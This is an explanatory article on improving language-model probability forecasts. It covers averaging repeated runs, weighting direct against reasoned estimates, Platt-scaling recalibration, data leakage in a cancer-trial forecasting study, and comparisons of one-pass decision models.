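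Averaging five runs removes 80% of the variance between runs, and averaging ten removes 90%. Alur and colleagues lowered their Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1182 to 0.1140 by averaging ten runs. This implies that single runs typically varied by about 7 percentage points, and that five runs would have given nearly nine-tenths of the improvement.

Adding more runs does not remove the first term, the error that all the runs share. Different models may share less of this error. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected estimates from 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions and stresses that a useful crowd needs weakly correlated errors, not just a wide spread of estimates. A weak model can still make the average worse. On the cancer-trial forecasts described below, the average of four models ranked the trials less accurately than the best model alone (AUROC 0.860 versus 0.899).

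People can also benefit from averaging their own guesses. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions twice and found that the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess. The benefit was greater when three weeks separated the guesses, presumably because people had forgotten some of their first thoughts. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and then estimate again. Averaging helped more with this instruction than without it. Starting a fresh conversation similarly removes a model's earlier thoughts from its context, although the model keeps whatever biases it learned in training.

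A more elaborate way to combine estimates is to average their log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which gives 0.81 in the Starship example. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports a small improvement from this, but an estimate of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log odds and must first be moved slightly toward 0.5. Asking a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number is riskier. When Alur and colleagues tried this, it scored 0.1168, worse than the simple average's 0.1140, because the model gave outliers too much weight. A version that searched for facts to settle the disagreements scored 0.1125, although a similar method did worse than the simple average in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*.

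The average can also include a market price, if one is available. On 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. A combination with about a third of the weight on the AI forecast scored 0.106.

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better decision in every case. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses questions whose exact probabilities can be calculated. For one event with a probability of 0.694, the decision model Jev gave 0.84 in one question format and 0.97 in another. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and passing the case to a person carries a loss of 0.10, so answering is better only when the probability of being right is above 90%. The average of the two forecasts, 0.905, leads the user to answer, with an expected loss of 0.306. Picking one of the two forecasts at random leads the user to answer only half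 the time, with an expected loss of 0.203.

### Adding the direct estimate

The same algebra shows when a direct estimate is worth including. Let $B_d$ and $B_r$ be the Brier scores of the direct estimates and of the averaged reasoned ones over many questions, and let $G$ be the mean squared gap between them. If the direct estimate has weight $w$, the combination scores

$$wB_d + (1-w)B_r - w(1-w)G$$

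Suppose the direct estimates score 0.20, the reasoned ones score 0.18, and the two typically differ by 20 percentage points, so $G = 0.04$. The best weight for the direct estimate is then 0.25, and the combination scores 0.1775. The direct estimate helps even though it is worse, because some of its errors cancel errors in the reasoned estimate. But if $G$ were less than the 0.02 difference between the two scores, giving the direct estimate any weight would make the forecast worse.

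Estimating these quantities well takes a few hundred resolved questions. With fewer, one can count the direct estimate as one more forecast in the average.

### What a large gap may mean

Suppose the direct estimate is 0.40 and the reasoned average is 0.85. Reasoning may have brought in a relevant fact that a quick answer misses, such as a deadline that falls after a scheduled vote. It may also have led the model to an unjustified conclusion, or the two prompts may have led the model to interpret the question differently.

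The gap does show that something is wrong. If $a$ and $b$ are estimates of the same probability $q$, then

$$\frac{|a-q|+|b-q|}{2} \ge \frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

so the average error is at least half the gap. In the Jev example, half the gap is 0.065, while the average error is 0.211. Both numbers were too high, and comparing them can't reveal an error they share. Over 1,000 questions, Chen and Li found that this lower bound accounted for only 11% to 52% of the actual error, depending on the model. The gap was also not consistently better than the model's confidence for deciding which questions to leave to a person.

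They compared two ways of asking a question, not a direct estimate with a reasoned one. Nobody seems to have tested whether the gap between direct and reasoned forecasts predicts their errors. The nearest evidence suggests that disagreement often just means that a question is hard. In *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), AI forecasts of price movements were off by an average of 21.05 percentage points when they disagreed most and by 10.31 when they disagreed least. But a forecast of no change had almost the same average errors, 21.15 and 9.89 points.

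The gap between the two estimates also doesn't show which one to trust. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which studies models that score other models' replies, reports that slow judgments corrected many mistakes in fast ones but were wrong in some cases where the fast judgments were right.

A large gap between the immediate and reasoned estimates is therefore a reason to examine the forecast further. If the reasoned estimates range from 0.20 to 0.95, much of the gap may be chance, and more runs will help. If they all lie near 0.85, they may depend on the same fact, which is worth checking. If the question involves dates or counting, the reasoned estimate is probably better.

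Comparing a model's answers to related questions provides another check. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These estimates contradict each other because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. It is better to show the model the evidence behind both estimates and ask again than to lower the second estimate to 40%. Lowering it would remove the contradiction, but might discard information from polls that the model considered only for that estimate.

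### Recalibration

*Platt scaling*, the most common correction, adjusts the log odds of a forecast $p$ to give a new forecast $p'$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

If $a$ is less than 1, forecasts move toward 50%. For example, $a=0.5$ and $b=0$ turn 90% into 75%, because the odds go from 9 to their square root, 3. A value greater than 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, so $a=2$ turns 75% back into 90%. The constant $b$ raises or lowers all forecasts. One chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit past outcomes.

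Different systems need corrections in opposite directions. Alur and colleagues found that their system's forecasts were too cautious. In one case, the model lowered its forecast that a swimming record would stand from 98% to 97%, to allow for small risks such as an official time trial during training. They corrected the forecasts using $a = \sqrt{3}$, a value from earlier research that turns 60% into 67%, and their score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. By contrast, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) found that models' stated forecasts were overconfident. Platt scaling improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found no clear benefit from correction for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

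Borrowing a correction from another system is therefore risky. Averaging also makes forecasts less extreme, so a correction fitted to single estimates may not suit their average. Even a correction fitted to the same model can fail on new questions. When Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and applied it to questions from the prediction market Kalshi, Qwen3-32B's Brier score worsened from 0.238 to 0.251.

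Their own method did better there, scoring 0.228. A small language model takes the question and the original forecast as input and outputs a distribution of possible probabilities. It is trained on outcomes and on human forecasts, which show how much people disagreed. A single outcome can't show how wide the distribution should be, because it fits distributions with the same mean equally well. For instance, Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 0.6, but the second is much narrower. For Claude Sonnet 4, the method scored 0.128 when trained on outcomes alone and 0.125 with human forecasts added. This is only slightly better than Platt scaling, but because the small model uses the question, it can also change how the forecasts are ranked, which Platt scaling can't.

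When few questions have resolved, it may be best not to recalibrate. If 50 forecasts near 70% have resolved, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is as large as many of the errors recalibration is meant to correct.

The source of the resolved questions also matters. Testing a model on old questions is quick, but its searches may reveal the answers. Alur and colleagues told a search service to return nothing from after July 2024, but it returned a share price from July 2025. A correction fitted to such forecasts would make later ones overconfident. Forecasts recorded before the outcome avoid this problem. Two methods should be compared on the same questions, since differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*.

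### Forecasts of cancer trials

Recalibration made a large difference to one reasoning model in Fezzi (2026), *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*. Four models estimated the chance that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would be completed rather than stopped early. About 75% of the trials were completed.

| Model | Brier score | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
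| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, thinking mode | 0.223 | 0.148 |

DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Its score was worse than 0.193, the score from using the completion rate of earlier trials as the forecast for every trial. After recalibration, its score was clearly better than 0.193.

The published averages show roughly what the correction did. If all of DeepSeek's answers had been 0 or 100, its average forecast of 67% and its Brier score would imply that about 46% of the trials it gave 0 and 89% of those it gave 100 were completed. Replacing its answers with those percentages gives a Brier score of 0.145, close to the reported 0.148. On this estimate, the answers contained useful information, but a 0 corresponded to about an even chance of completion.

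Averaging repeated runs would probably have helped too, because DeepSeek's forecast jumped between 0 and 100 over six identical runs on 21% of a subset of 150 trials.

DeepSeek answered only in thinking mode, so the study doesn't show that reasoning caused its extreme answers. GPT-5.5 also reasons by default, and its forecasts were much better calibrated. DeepSeek wrote about 4,600 tokens per reply and GPT-5.5 about 1,000, but the models differ in many other ways. Running DeepSeek on the same trials with thinking off would be a better test.

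All of these scores also overstate how well the models would predict new trials. The prompts included the number of patients enrolled, which is often low because a trial stopped early. The models also recognised many of the trials, giving the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them when given only the design. Without enrolment figures, AUROCs were 0.72 to 0.90 on the main set, but 0.57 to 0.72 on 136 trials whose final status appeared after GPT-5.5's training data ended.

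### Models that answer in one pass

Decision models such as Jev give only direct estimates. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary language models on 78,362 questions from 87 tasks, including detecting phishing and judging whether a patch fixes a bug. The table gives multi-class Brier scores, which aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no forecasts.

| System | Accuracy, all tasks | Brier score, all tasks | Accuracy, forecasting | Cost per 1,000 requests |
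|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low reasoning effort | 81.1% | 0.232 | 61.6% | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning off | 77.4% | 0.340 | 53.3% | $2.83 |
| Jev | 72.6% | 0.349 | 44.1% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | 71.2% | 0.461 | 49.2% | $0.14 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 68.6% | 0.424 | 48.3% | $0.11 |

Jev was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 Luna overall and gave much better probabilities, but all the decision models were weak at forecasting. The best of them, OpenAI Decisions, was 13.3 percentage points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

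Much of that gap may come from the strength of the underlying models rather than from reasoning. OpenAI Decisions runs on GPT-6 Luna and was less than 1 point behind it on forecasting. GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off scored 53.3% on forecasting, slightly better than Grok 4.7, which reasons and scored 52.1%. The published results give only accuracy for forecasting, so they don't show how good the probabilities were.

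Chen and colleagues also varied how long some open models could reason. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy over all the tasks rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. Its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%. The confidence values are token probabilities read after a single chain of thought, which tend to be close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

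### When a direct estimate is enough

A direct estimate is often enough for routine decisions that need no calculation, especially if there are many of them and mistakes do little harm. In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) show how to choose such cases. They read a model's probabilities for the options before and after thinking, and use past cases with known answers to find a confidence level above which direct answers should be wrong no more than 5% of the time. By this method, Qwen3.5-27B could answer 24.5% of 8,359 test decisions directly, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. The 4-billion-parameter version could answer only 6.5%, and the 9-billion-parameter version none.

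By contrast, on problems that take several steps, such as date arithmetic and counting under conditions, the largest of these models was right 52.3% of the time when it answered directly and 87.5% of the time after thinking.

Direct answers can be better than reasoned ones when the available information doesn't settle a question. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models correctly recognised such questions 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, but 62.1% with the longest reasoning. Reasoning made almost no difference on the control questions.

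In forecasting, direct estimates are most useful for screening. A forecaster can get one for each of a thousand questions, with recent news in the prompt, and save repeated reasoning for those where a better estimate could change a decision. Low confidence alone is a poor reason to choose a question for more reasoning, because Ding and colleagues found that the decisions their model was least sure of were often not the ones that reasoning corrected. A forecast may be uncertain because evidence is missing, in which case another search could help more than further reasoning.
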